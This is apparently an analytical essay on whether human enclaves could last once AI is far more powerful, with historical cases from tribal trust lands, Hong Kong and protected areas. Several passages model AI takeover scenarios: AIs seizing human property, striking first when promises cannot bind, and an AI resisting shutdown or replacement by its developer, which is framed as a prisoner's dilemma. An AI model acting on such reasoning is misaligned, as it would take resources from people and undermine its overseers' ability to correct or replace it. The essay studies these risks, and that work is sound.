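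In a human reserve after advanced AI, the right to leave is worth very little if people cannot earn a living outside. They would need an income they could take with them, like the dividend in Plan A, or a choice of several enclaves with different rules. A choice of enclaves would also relieve the pressure within each one, because someone who disliked its customs could move to another and still be protected.

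### When the protector keeps the accounts

The guarantor can also change life inside a reserve by running it. Congress divided tribal land into parcels and kept many of them in trust, and the government still holds about 11 million acres for individual Native Americans. It collects the rent from grazing, timber and oil, and is supposed to pass it on to them.

In 1996 a group of account holders led by Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued for a proper account of what they were owed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports that the government conceded it did not know how many accounts it was supposed to administer or the correct balance of each. The Treasury had allowed officials to destroy documents once they were six years and seven months old. The land records were complicated because each generation of heirs had divided the parcels further.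 The department estimated that 58,000 tracts had more than 1.4 million separate ownership shares, or about 24 per tract.

A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties as trustee. In 2003 he ordered a full historical accounting. A month later, Congress suspended the duty to carry it out, saying that it could cost more than $6 billion and that spending so much could devastate Native communities. Congress then limited the money available for the accounting. In 2008 another judge concluded that a proper accounting was impossible on the budget Congress had provided.

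The account holders claimed a shortfall of $3.6 billion over 122 years, plus about $43 billion for the benefit the government had gained from holding their money. The government replied that some of the missing receipts had never belonged to individuals, because tribes' money and refundable deposits passed through the same Treasury account. The judge mostly accepted this and awarded $455.6 million. An appeals court overturned his rulings in 2009, and the two sides settled that December for $3.4 billion, including nearly $2 billion to buy up the fragmented shares of land. According to figures from the Native American Rights Fund, the rest came to about $5,000 for each of 300,000 account holders. The settlement became final in November 2012, sixteen years after the account holders sued.

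The owners lost out because the government kept their books and they had no practical way to check them, though no one had taken the land and the case did not establish that officials had stolen the money. When a court tried to make the government check its own books, Congress could change the rules and withhold the funding.

### What changes when residents govern

Tribes began to take over such work from federal agencies after a 1975 law allowed them to run federal programmes under contract. At first they had to follow the agencies' priorities and procedures. Amendments in 1988 and 1994 led to broader agreements called compacts, which let a tribe design its own programmes and move money between them.

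Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded a Harvard research project on tribal economies, argue that self-government is the only policy that has worked for Native Americans. In *American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance* (2022), Kalt reports that income per person on reservations in the 48 contiguous states fell during the 1980s but later rose by 61% after inflation, compared with 17% nationally. The poverty rate among reservation families with children fell from 47.3% in 1989 to 23.5%.

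An obvious rival explanation is casinos, which spread over the same period. Cornell and Kalt (2010), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, test this by comparing reservations with and without them during the 1990s:

| Growth after inflation, 1990–2000 | Income per person | Household income |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations with casinos | 36% | 24% |
| Reservations without casinos | 30% | 33% |
| United States | 11% | 4% |

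Casino money was also very concentrated. In 1998, tribes with about 5% of the Native population on reservations earned 56% of the revenue. So casinos can't be the main reason for the growth in the 1990s.

Federal spending is harder to rule out. Kalt says the budget of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the main federal agency on reservations, fell by 3% after inflation between 1990 and 2000. But his footnote shows the budget going from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion with 23% inflation, which is a rise of about 14% after inflation. That rise is too small to account for all of the growth, but it weakens his claim that federal money had nothing to do with it.

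Studies of particular services come closer to isolating the effect of tribal control. In a study of 75 tribes, each skilled forestry job that moved from the federal bureau to a tribe raised timber output by 38,000 board feet and the price by 4.5%, with log quality held constant and the harvest within sustainable limits. In a National Indian Health Board survey of 83 health facilities, 86% of those under compacts reported that waiting times improved after the tribe took over, and none reported that they worsened. Cornell and Kalt attribute such gains to managers who answer to the people they serve and know what those people want.

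None of this was an experiment, so the tribes that took control may already have been better organised. The health facilities also reported their own results. Self-government didn't help everyone. Many tribes had inherited constitutions, drafted by federal officials in the 1930s, that didn't provide for independent courts or separate the council from the chief executive. Kalt finds that tribes did better when their institutions supplied these checks in a form their own people considered legitimate. Average income on reservations is still about half the national figure.

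The evidence that self-government preserves a culture is weaker than the evidence that it raises incomes. Some tribes have used their schools to revive their languages, and Cornell and Kalt say that children on some reservations now speak the Native language more than adults do. Their table of 2000 census data for 26 reservations gives the share of people who speak a language other than English at home, both for adults and for everyone over four. Including children raises the share on 11 reservations and lowers it on 14. It lowers the share on seven of the nine reservations where about half of adults or more speak such a language. At San Carlos Apache, the share is 64% for adults but 46% with children included. Some of the increases could reflect other languages, such as Spanish.

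### A human enclave supplied by AI

Suppose ten million people live on a reserve where AI systems grow the food, run the hospitals and guard the border. Within about fifty years, there might be nobody of working age who had ever run a farm or performed an operation. The residents could prevent this by paying some people to practise these skills without AI. If 5% of five million working adults did so, 250,000 people would have the skills. They would protect the reserve well against an accidental breakdown in supplies, but much less well against a guarantor that wanted the land, since it could take the farms.

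An AI guarantor would probably keep far better records than the Treasury did. But residents would find those records even harder to check than Cobell found the Treasury's, because she could hire accountants as capable as the government's. Residents would need auditors as capable as the guarantor and independent of it, which in practice probably means other AI systems.

The argument for self-government would also change. On reservations, residents often knew more than distant officials about what would work. An AI might know more than any resident about irrigation or medicine, so leaving those decisions to residents could make services worse. Residents would still have the best claim to decide what their community was for and which outside influences to let in. But even on those questions, they might govern themselves in name only if they asked the AI how to vote and always took its advice.

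A guarantor with its own idea of what humans should be like might also keep them as they were in the period it prefers. This would be Waldron's snapshot applied to a whole species. Soares's fear that an AI would prefer an improved imitation of humans is similar, except that the AI would alter people to match its idea instead of preventing them from changing.

### A reserve for unhurried work

One value a reserve might protect is that people should be able to do useful work carefully and at their own pace. If a carpenter spends 40 hours on a chair and a machine makes one just as good for the price of one hour of her time, the reserve pays her for the other 39 hours.

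Once a fund pays a chairmaker to keep working by hand, her income depends on the fund rather than on anyone who needs a chair. She used to work slowly because a good joint takes time. If the fund pays her to be slow, her work becomes a performance, especially if most of the buyers come to watch. The value of careful handwork might survive better if the fund gave her an unconditional income and let her sell chairs to whoever wanted them, but she would then be free to buy a machine and stop working by hand.

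The fund could require her not to use it. Somebody would then have to define unhurried work, and a distant trustee would tend to choose something easy to measure, such as a minimum of 40 hours per chair. A carpenter skilled enough to finish a chair in 30 hours would have to waste ten more. Carpenters who wrote their own rules could avoid this problem, much as tribal foresters improved on the federal bureau.

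But carpenters who can rewrite the rules can also abolish them. Apprentices might prefer other work, and those who stayed might vote to let machines do the sanding, and later the joints. A founder who wanted to protect the carpenters should accept that result, while one who wanted to protect the work would consider it a failure. The founder can write a ban on machines into the terms of the fund, but the ban keeps the practice going only as long as some people freely choose to work under it.

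## Would powerful AIs honour an enclave's rights?

An enclave, whether it is a fund for chairmakers, an island or a forest, lasts only as long as everyone strong enough to take it leaves it alone. AI systems much stronger than humans could take one. Slight kindness might stop them if they lost little by holding back, but Robin Hanson has suggested a reason for restraint that doesn't require them to care about humans at all.

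### The retirees of a robot nation

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would have few skills to sell there, so they would mostly want low prices and safety from theft. The locals' values would matter little as long as the locals obeyed the law. Hanson thinks humans should judge future robots the same way. Robots will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covers humans, humans can live on what they own even when they no longer run the world.

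Hanson returned to the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains. Humans start out rich because they own everything from which that economy grows. He points out that people today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because they have personal ties to pensioners and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system on which everyone else relies. He hopes ems would spare humans for similar reasons.

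In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi applies the argument to AIs in general and recommends letting them own property, so that they have something to lose. His example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because all other owners would then fear being next, and would work and invest less. He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, he said in an interview (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole decline.

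Filan objected that Alaskans work, whereas humans in this future would produce nothing. AIs could adopt a rule that protects only useful owners. Assadi replied that there will probably be many kinds of AI, and that the weaker ones will expect newer models to make them obsolete too. They would then be living on their savings and producing nothing, as humans would be, so the rule would threaten them. This argument holds only if AIs expect to be overtaken, and they have less reason to fear that if engineers can keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded as well, and Filan answered that AIs are probably much easier to upgrade, because engineers can examine their insides and keep records of their training.

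Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in continued AI progress. His argument can be checked against history, so this interest isn't a reason to reject it.

### Secure deeds on taken land

British settlers founded South Australia in 1836 without a treaty with the Aboriginal peoples who lived there. In 1858 the colony adopted a new system of land registration, in which an entry in the government's register is proof of ownership. Many other countries copied the system because it made ownership so secure. The colonists had taken the land from Aboriginal peoples only a generation earlier, but that did not seem to make them doubt their own property rights.

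American law explicitly distinguished the two kinds of owner. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land, but that only the government, not private buyers, could acquire it from them. Settlers' titles were valid because they derived from government grants, so taking more Native land created new secure titles without weakening existing ones.

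The Cherokee took many of the steps that follow from the shared-law argument. They ran farms, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and hired lawyers. Georgia extended its laws over them, barred them from testifying against white people in court, and in 1832 gave their land to white citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The army removed most of the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and thousands died.

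Assadi regards this removal as a serious mistake. He argues that other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously, which made later wars worse. He adds that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser to the Mongols, is said to have talked them out of killing the people of conquered China and turning their fields into pasture by arguing that taxing them would be better. The clearest case Assadi knows of a total seizure that benefited the conquerors is Tasmania, where a far more advanced society arrived suddenly and found no authorities it could negotiate with.

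But the peoples who kept some of their property were mostly useful to their conquerors. Indian and Chinese farmers grew crops and paid taxes that their conquerors would have lost by removing them. The settlers who took land from the Cherokee in Georgia and from Aboriginal Tasmanians had their own people to work it. AIs that wanted land would have machines to work it, so humans' position would be more like that of the Cherokee than that of the Chinese farmers.

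By the 1930s, German Jews had lived for decades under the same property law as their neighbours, whereas the Cherokee arguably never fully belonged to the settlers' legal system. In 1938 the Nazi government nevertheless ordered Jews to register their assets, and then took most of what they had left. Other Germans did not generally conclude that their own houses were at risk, and many bought Jewish property cheaply. In Russia, by contrast, the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner. Assadi's strongest economic evidence therefore concerns attacks on property in general, and is less relevant to robbing a single identifiable group.

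### Drawing a line around humans

The shared-law argument works only if humans and AIs hold their property under one legal system, so that weakening human claims also weakens AI claims. The argument also fails if AIs can draw a clear distinction that excludes only humans from the system's protection.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the second condition would fail. An AI might think no worse of another AI for taking human property, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to check whether a partner was honest by inspecting its mind, instead of inferring it from how the partner treated humans. Or two AIs could jointly build a third that both trusted.

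Assadi doubts that such tools would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also notes that Amazon doesn't seize the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better than he is at organising people. But the stall is protected by a state that Amazon doesn't control. The example shows that a strong guarantor can protect a weak owner, but not whether strong owners would protect one without such a guarantor.

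An AI could easily check who is human, so the line between humans and AIs is about as clear as any. Debt and shared ownership might blur it. Suppose humans own land worth 100 and have borrowed 60 against it from AI lenders. An AI that seizes the land and cancels all claims on it takes 40 from the humans and 60 from the lenders, which gives the lenders a reason to resist. If the AI promises to honour the loans, the lenders lose nothing and no longer have that reason. Debt and shared ownership therefore help most when human and AI claims are hard to separate.

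An enclave with its own charter, a mapped boundary and only human inhabitants is very easy to separate from everything else. The shared-law argument therefore gives its inhabitants less protection than it gives someone who owns ordinary shares in ordinary companies.

### A promise with nothing behind it

AIs could also promise to respect an enclave, but they would make the promise while they still needed human consent and would have to keep it after they no longer did. This is a commitment problem, in which a stronger party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop it.

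The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states fight even though fighting destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a state in decline may attack a rising one, because it cannot trust any deal that the rising state will later be strong enough to break.

Suppose humans and AIs divide 100 units of resources now and 1,000 units later, after the economy has grown. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war destroys 20 of the first 100 units. Later, the AIs will be able to take whatever they like, and would lose 10 units by doing so.

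| | Humans expect | AIs expect |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 540 | 540 |
| An equal split in both periods | 550 | 550 |
| Peace, when the AIs will take what they can later | At most 110 | At least 990 |

Both sides prefer the equal split to war. But in the later period the AIs would rather lose 10 units by fighting than hand over 500, so they will not leave the humans more than 10. Even if the AIs give up all 100 units now, the humans can expect only 110 from peace. So the humans do better to attack now, while the odds are even, although war leaves both sides worse off. The AIs can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first.

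The AIs can still make small promises. If humans ask for no more than 10 units later, the AIs would lose at least as much by seizing them as they would gain, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. People who mainly want a secure place to live might prefer 1% of the later total to an even chance of losing everything. But as the AIs grow stronger, they are likely to lose less by seizing resources, which would reduce the amount humans can safely hold.

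### Hong Kong's fifty years

Hong Kong is a modern example of a powerful guarantor's long-term promise to an enclave. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return the colony to China in 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs, and would keep its social and economic systems and its freedoms unchanged for 50 years. China then wrote these policies into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution.

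Article 23 of the Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The local government tried in 2003 but withdrew its bill after about half a million people marched against it. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off months of protests, some of them violent. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law directly. The law covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, carries sentences of up to life, and overrides local law where the two conflict. The public first saw the full text when it took effect that night. Courts later convicted 45 opposition politicians and activists, most of whom had organised or stood in an unofficial primary election. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

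The British government says that China has been in breach of the Joint Declaration since then. Beijing replies that national security is the central government's responsibility in every country, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the required laws. It says that rioters had wrecked public buildings, that some activists had asked foreign governments for sanctions, and that the new law restored order and affects only a small minority. It also says that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes, free movement of capital and common-law courts, and Xi Jinping said in 2022 that there was no reason to change the arrangement.

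Beijing's case is stronger on elections than on freedoms. The Joint Declaration required only that the legislature be formed by elections, and the British had not allowed any for most of their rule. But the declaration also named freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and people have since gone to prison for saying or publishing things that were lawful in 2019.

No neutral party could settle the dispute, because the Basic Law gives the final power to interpret it to a committee of China's legislature, and the Joint Declaration names no court. China had also become much less dependent on the city. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18% as large as the mainland's; by 2020 the figure was under 3%. The protests clearly prompted the new law, and Hong Kong was still useful as a financial centre, so China's reduced dependence does not fully explain the law. But the parts of the arrangement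 that have lasted best are the ones China profits from.

### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument about governments in general, that states have served their citizens partly because they needed those citizens. Governments live largely on taxes that people pay out of their earnings, and they need workers to keep the economy going and soldiers and officials who will follow orders. If AI does all this work, a government can ignore its citizens and lose much less by doing so.

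Wars offer some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after asking both for enormous sacrifices. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

Oil states give a rough idea of how a government behaves when its income doesn't depend on its people's work. Kuwait and Qatar provide generously for their citizens but give them little say in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became very rich from oil while most people stayed poor. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states that depend on oil tend to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so a country's existing institutions may matter more than its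 oil income.

Some protections would survive the loss of economic usefulness. Officials may believe in the law, voters can remove a government as long as the losers accept the result, and states already support many people who will never work again. However, most of those people can vote and have relatives who work.

Replacing human soldiers with machines may matter more than replacing human taxpayers. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. An army of machines would refuse such an order only if someone had built it to refuse. Plan A calls for AIs that would refuse, so automation could also make a coup harder than it is now. The outcome would depend on who controlled the machines' training, and citizens would have less leverage over that person than over a government that needs them.

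### Making each side worth more alive

If mutual need protects people, a legal system could try to create more of it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law article first circulated in 2024, proposes giving advanced AIs the same rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

Salib and Goldstein start from the premise that an AI is now its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer would gain by replacing it with a model whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI would gain by resisting, because it cannot pursue its goals once it has been shut down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither tried.

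They conclude that promising the AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would probably fail. Humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring such a right as AIs became more capable, and the right makes one side better off only at the other's expense. A contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other is no better, because the side that was destroyed could not sue for the breach.

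Small trades between humans and AIs can work even where a grand treaty would fail. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, and a court could enforce that bargain. Each trade makes both sides a little richer, and attacking would end all future trades. Billions of such trades could have enough expected value to make peace the better choice for both sides.

How long an AI would respect human property rights depends on how much humans have to offer. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 unit a year to an AI that discounts the future at 3% a year. All future trade is then worth about 33 units. If seizing human property would bring in 20 units, the AI gains more by continuing to trade. If human contributions fall to half a unit a year, future trade is worth only about 17 units, and the AI gains more by seizing the property. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage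 to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think, though it didn't save most horses when machines took over their work.

Assadi supports similar rights but doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire humans, relying instead on AIs' fear for their own property. He also expects the rights to improve AIs' motives, because a company that couldn't confiscate its AI's wages would have to train an AI that wanted to repay the cost of creating it. Salib discussed doubts about whether companies could make money this way, among others, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

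The two-period example raises a further difficulty. AIs that can own property will accumulate it, and they may outgrow humans faster than AIs that remain property. Rights that make peace more attractive today could therefore lead AIs to stop needing peace sooner. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal leaves many routes to catastrophe open, and treat these rights as a foundation for later rules imposing duties on AIs.

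### A charter that does not age

All these arguments concern whether the guarantor's existing interests favour restraint. Advanced AI might also make it possible to build a guarantor that wants to keep the promise. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that digital minds could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be a lock-in, meaning that a value or institution becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

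Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and successors reinterpret what the founders wrote. A digital institution could store a whole mind that understood the founders' intentions, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to keep them from decaying. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares consulting such a mind to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to decide what the US Constitution means.

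A working mind might still change its values as it learned. To guard against this, the guarantor of an enclave could wake a fresh copy of the original, which would have had no chance to drift, whenever it faced a hard case, such as a valuable ore deposit beneath the enclave. The guarantor could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. If each of 11 copies had a 10% chance of judging wrongly, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all 11 had inherited the same flaw from the original, voting would not correct it.

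Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. Developers would first have to learn how to give AIs the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The institution might also have to suppress some lines of philosophical thought that could change its views. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays about this century's importance relied on lock-in, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*.

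A perfectly faithful guarantor would also enforce a bad charter perfectly. Had one guarded South Africa's homelands, they might never have ended.

### A century that lasts 100,000 years

Hanson expects brain emulations to run typically at about 1,000 times human speed, according to MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. A guarantor that thought at that speed would experience 100,000 years in one human century. If it broke promises as often per experienced year as Amazonian governments cut back nature reserves, or about 0.5% a year, half of its enclaves would lose some protection within about 50 days. For an enclave to have a 90% chance of lasting a human century, the risk of a broken promise would have to be about one in a million per experienced year.

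The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to *The Age of Em* in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans owned, the risk per human year would be about 40%. That figure requires roughly 100 em generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%. At that rate, humans would still have only a 13% chance of keeping their property for ten years. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last only a year or two.

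The calculation assumes that the danger grows with the guarantor's thinking time. That seems right for political dangers, such as a new faction or philosophy within the guarantor, but wrong for physical ones, because ore doesn't become scarce 1,000 times faster when the people who want it think faster. A guarantor can also decline to reopen a question, however much time it has.

The inhabitants would find it harder to defend themselves if their guarantor thought much faster than they did. If they took a week to agree on a reply to a proposed change, a guarantor running at 1,000 times their speed would wait the equivalent of 19 years. The Sioux spent more than a century seeking compensation for the Black Hills, and a lawsuit lasting one human year would last 1,000 years at the guarantor's speed. Human inhabitants would need representatives who could think as fast as the guarantor, and would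 have to trust those representatives with decisions that humans had no time to review.

### One ruler or many

Which of these considerations matters most depends on how many powers there are. A single ruling AI has nobody to fear, so it could rob humans without endangering its own property, and the shared-law argument gives it no reason for restraint. Assadi accepts this but thinks there is only a 5–10% chance that AIs will improve their own software so explosively that one could pull far ahead of the rest. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* treats a single dominant AI as a real possibility. Under a single ruler, the enclave depends on whether the ruler's values include it. Thinking quickly need not make such a ruler less reliable, because with no competitors it can stop, consult fresh copies of itself and leave settled questions alone.

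Many rival AIs would have more reason than a single dominant AI to protect property in general, and humans may be able to ally with some of them against others. But no one AI could enforce a charter if the others objected, and an AI that keeps resetting itself to its original values may fall behind rivals that learn. Alliances among AIs would also shift at the AIs' own speed, so the 100,000 years make it much riskier for an enclave to depend on a balance among them.

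The number of powers may matter less where defence is easy. One commenter on an Overcoming Bias post about space settlements was more worried about lock-in under a world government, or a few closely coordinated governments, if settlements could also easily hold off incoming probes. With such strong defences, a settlement might keep its own charter even if its neighbours were hostile. Humans living on Earth among much stronger AIs are unlikely to have that protection.

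One of the rival AIs may also defeat the others, and an enclave that had relied on their need for a shared law would then lose that protection. A charter could bind the winner only if it was part of every serious contender's values before the contest was decided, when each was under the most pressure to give up anything that slowed it down.

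## What would make an enclave last?

Suppose the founders of an enclave want a 90% chance that it will still be intact in 10,000 years, which is roughly how long people have farmed. If the hazard rate *h* is constant,

(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *h* ≈ 0.001%

The enclave can afford a yearly risk of only about 1 in 100,000, some 500 times lower than the rough Amazonian figure of 0.5%.

Protection this good exists for short periods, as it did for England's listed buildings in 2025. But 10,000 years would include many years like 1979, when owners applied to demolish far more listed buildings than in 2025.

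Experience could hardly confirm such a low rate. Even if reserves had a combined record of 300,000 years without a loss, ten times as long as that of all World Heritage sites, an observer could be only 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 100,000. The founders would therefore have to rely on features that seem to reduce the risk. If each feature independently halved the risk, they would need nine.

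### Land that few people want

Governments already tend to put reserves on land that few people want. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, found this pattern in most of the 147 countries they studied, and it was strongest for reserves with the strictest rules.

In *What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas?* (2020), Keles, Delacote and colleagues looked at which reserves governments shrank or abolished in the Brazilian Amazon between 2006 and 2015. Reserves closer to roads and cities were at greater risk.

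Their model, like the study of Myanmar, treats each cut as a bargain between development and conservation. In the model, profitable forest matters more to both sides, because it is also the forest people would clear if it lost protection. The losses near cities suggest that development agencies often had enough bargaining power to get their way.

This evidence transfers poorly to a world with advanced AI. Distance protects an Amazonian forest because trucks are expensive to run and roads are expensive to build. For machines that build their own roads, strong sunlight, ore or cold water for cooling might matter more than distance. A hot desert is remote by today's standards but could be an excellent site for solar panels. Founders should look for land that would be unattractive under many different technologies, and expect some of their predictions to be wrong.

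### Small reserves, or many

Small reserves seem safer than large ones, especially where many people live nearby. Symes, Rao and colleagues (2016), in *Why do we lose protected areas?*, found this pattern in 342 legal cutbacks in 44 tropical and subtropical countries over 110 years. They think the motive is economic, since a larger reserve usually has a higher opportunity cost.

However, a large reserve may lose only a corner to a cutback that could eliminate a small one. A reserve also has to be big enough for what it shelters. A people needs enough members to find partners and staff a hospital, and enough land to feed them if supplies fail.

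Several small enclaves may be safer than one large enclave of the same total size. Suppose the large one has a 3% chance of being lost in a decade and each of ten small ones has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, there is almost a 10% chance of losing at least one of the ten, but practically no chance of losing them all. Most recorded cutbacks come from legal acts that affect many reserves at once, so the risks would not be independent under a single government, and the ten enclaves would need different guarantors.

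The available models are also better at predicting partial losses than outright abolition, the outcome that matters most for an enclave. *Predicted protected area downsizing impedes conservation progress across terrestrial ecoregions* (Kuempel, Chauvenet and colleagues, 2021) builds on the work of Symes and colleagues to simulate losses up to 2045, but it leaves out abolition because it is too rare to predict meaningfully.

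### A reserve that already works

Reserves that slow deforestation seem to keep their legal status longer. Tesfaw, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas*, studied Rondônia, a heavily deforested Brazilian state that had abolished reserves to make way for dams and rural settlements. They found that the state was more likely to abolish reserves whose forest was disappearing about as fast as the forest nearby, and that abolishing these reserves caused little or no further deforestation.

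Mongabay's *Protected areas with deforestation more likely to lose status in Brazilian state* (2018) covers 62 reserves, all under the same state's laws, so differences between legal systems can't explain why reserves with deforestation were more likely to lose their status. Influential supporters might explain it, because they could help a reserve keep both its trees and its legal status. In that case, better management alone would do less for a reserve's survival than the correlation suggests.

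The losses of protection that do the most damage may be the hardest to prevent. Duke University summarises a related study of Amazonian reserves that governments shrank or abolished between 2009 and 2012. Deforestation increased where a reserve had resisted pressure. Elsewhere, the loss of protection made little difference in the short run.

An enclave's equivalent of standing forest is a community that visibly uses its land. If half the houses are empty, or the residents keep up their customs only for tourists, an outsider can argue that very little would be lost by closing it. If founders wait to show that the enclave works until someone wants the land, they will probably be too late.

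### Making it as hard to end as to found

Golden Kroner and colleagues recommend that governments study and publicly debate cutting back a reserve as carefully as they would creating one. They say several parties should approve the cutback, including a level of government at least as high as the one that created the reserve. If a loss is unavoidable, the government should offset it with more protection elsewhere. *Global response to protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD)*, a motion put to the members of IUCN, the main international conservation union, similarly calls for cutbacks to follow procedures "equivalent to those governing" the establishment of a protected area.

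These are recommendations, and neither document tests whether countries with such rules lose fewer reserves. But past losses show what each rule might prevent.

Making a reserve as hard to undo as it was to create gives it little protection if creating it was easy. Presidents created the two Utah monuments with a signature, and another president shrank them the same way. Under the same rule, a charter that needed the approval of ten governments and a referendum would be much safer.

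Golden Kroner and colleagues also want legislators to consider a cutback separately from other policies. Congress opened the Arctic refuge to drilling in 2017 through a budget law whose main purpose was to cut taxes. The law passed the Senate by 51 votes to 48, under a procedure that prevents opponents from blocking a bill by prolonging debate. A separate drilling bill would normally have needed 60 votes to end debate, and senators could have opposed it without also opposing the tax cuts.

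Delay could help too, since governments often seize assets when they are short of money. Suppose one parliament in ten would vote to close an enclave. Requiring two successive parliaments to agree, with an election between them, would reduce the chance to 1 in 100 if their views were independent. The real chance would be higher, because political moods can outlast an election.

Offsets work better for forests than for homelands. A new enclave elsewhere might satisfy people who value self-government, but the Sioux would not accept other hills in place of the Black Hills.

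Even a demanding rule of this kind restrains only those who feel bound by it or whom someone else can stop. In the Sioux case, Congress took the hills without the signatures that the treaty required.

### Residents who can push back

Residents can help guard protected land. *Reserves Protect against Deforestation Fires in the Amazon* compares neighbouring reserves in Rondônia and finds few fires in the indigenous reserve but many in an area open to limited commercial use. The nearby parks also had few fires, probably because indigenous land surrounded them.

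Later evidence is less favourable to indigenous lands. According to *Changing patterns in deforestation avoidance by different protection types*, strict reserves in the Brazilian Amazon saved a larger share of their forest than indigenous lands did between 2009 and 2014. Both studies measure what happened to the forest, which is only indirect evidence of whether a people would keep its land.

Residents also need some power over the guarantor. Votes help as long as elections matter, though a small enclave can always be outvoted. Weapons helped Red Cloud, but they lose their value if the neighbours' technology improves faster. Allies can make up for too few votes or outdated weapons if they have their own reasons to help.

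Wealth that grows with the outside economy could pay for the rest. Suppose an enclave owns a broad portfolio of outside companies that earns 5% a year, while the world's total wealth grows by 3%. If the residents spend 2% of the portfolio each year, their share of world wealth stays the same. If they spend 4%, that share falls to a seventh of its original size within a century. With a constant share, they can keep hiring lawyers and AI advisers roughly as good as other people's. But the portfolio is useful only while outsiders respect the residents' ownership of it.

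### Antarctica's mining ban

Antarctica is the largest reserve on Earth, and it has no permanent inhabitants. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which set aside disputes over territory and devoted the continent to peace and science. The treaty did not settle whether anyone could mine there.

In 1988 the governments governing Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed supervised mining. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign it and proposed a ban, and France soon joined him. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, negotiators then needed just under a year to write an environmental protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. They adopted it in 1991, and it took effect in 1998. The ban was probably easier to agree on because no one was already mining in Antarctica.

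People often say that the ban expires in 2048. In fact it has no expiry date, but the procedure for changing it will be different from then on. At present, all the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs would have to agree. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference. Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* gives the text of the rules for lifting the ban at such a conference:

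- A majority of the parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991.
- The change must include a binding legal system for deciding whether and how anyone may mine.
- Three-quarters of the states that now have a vote must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.

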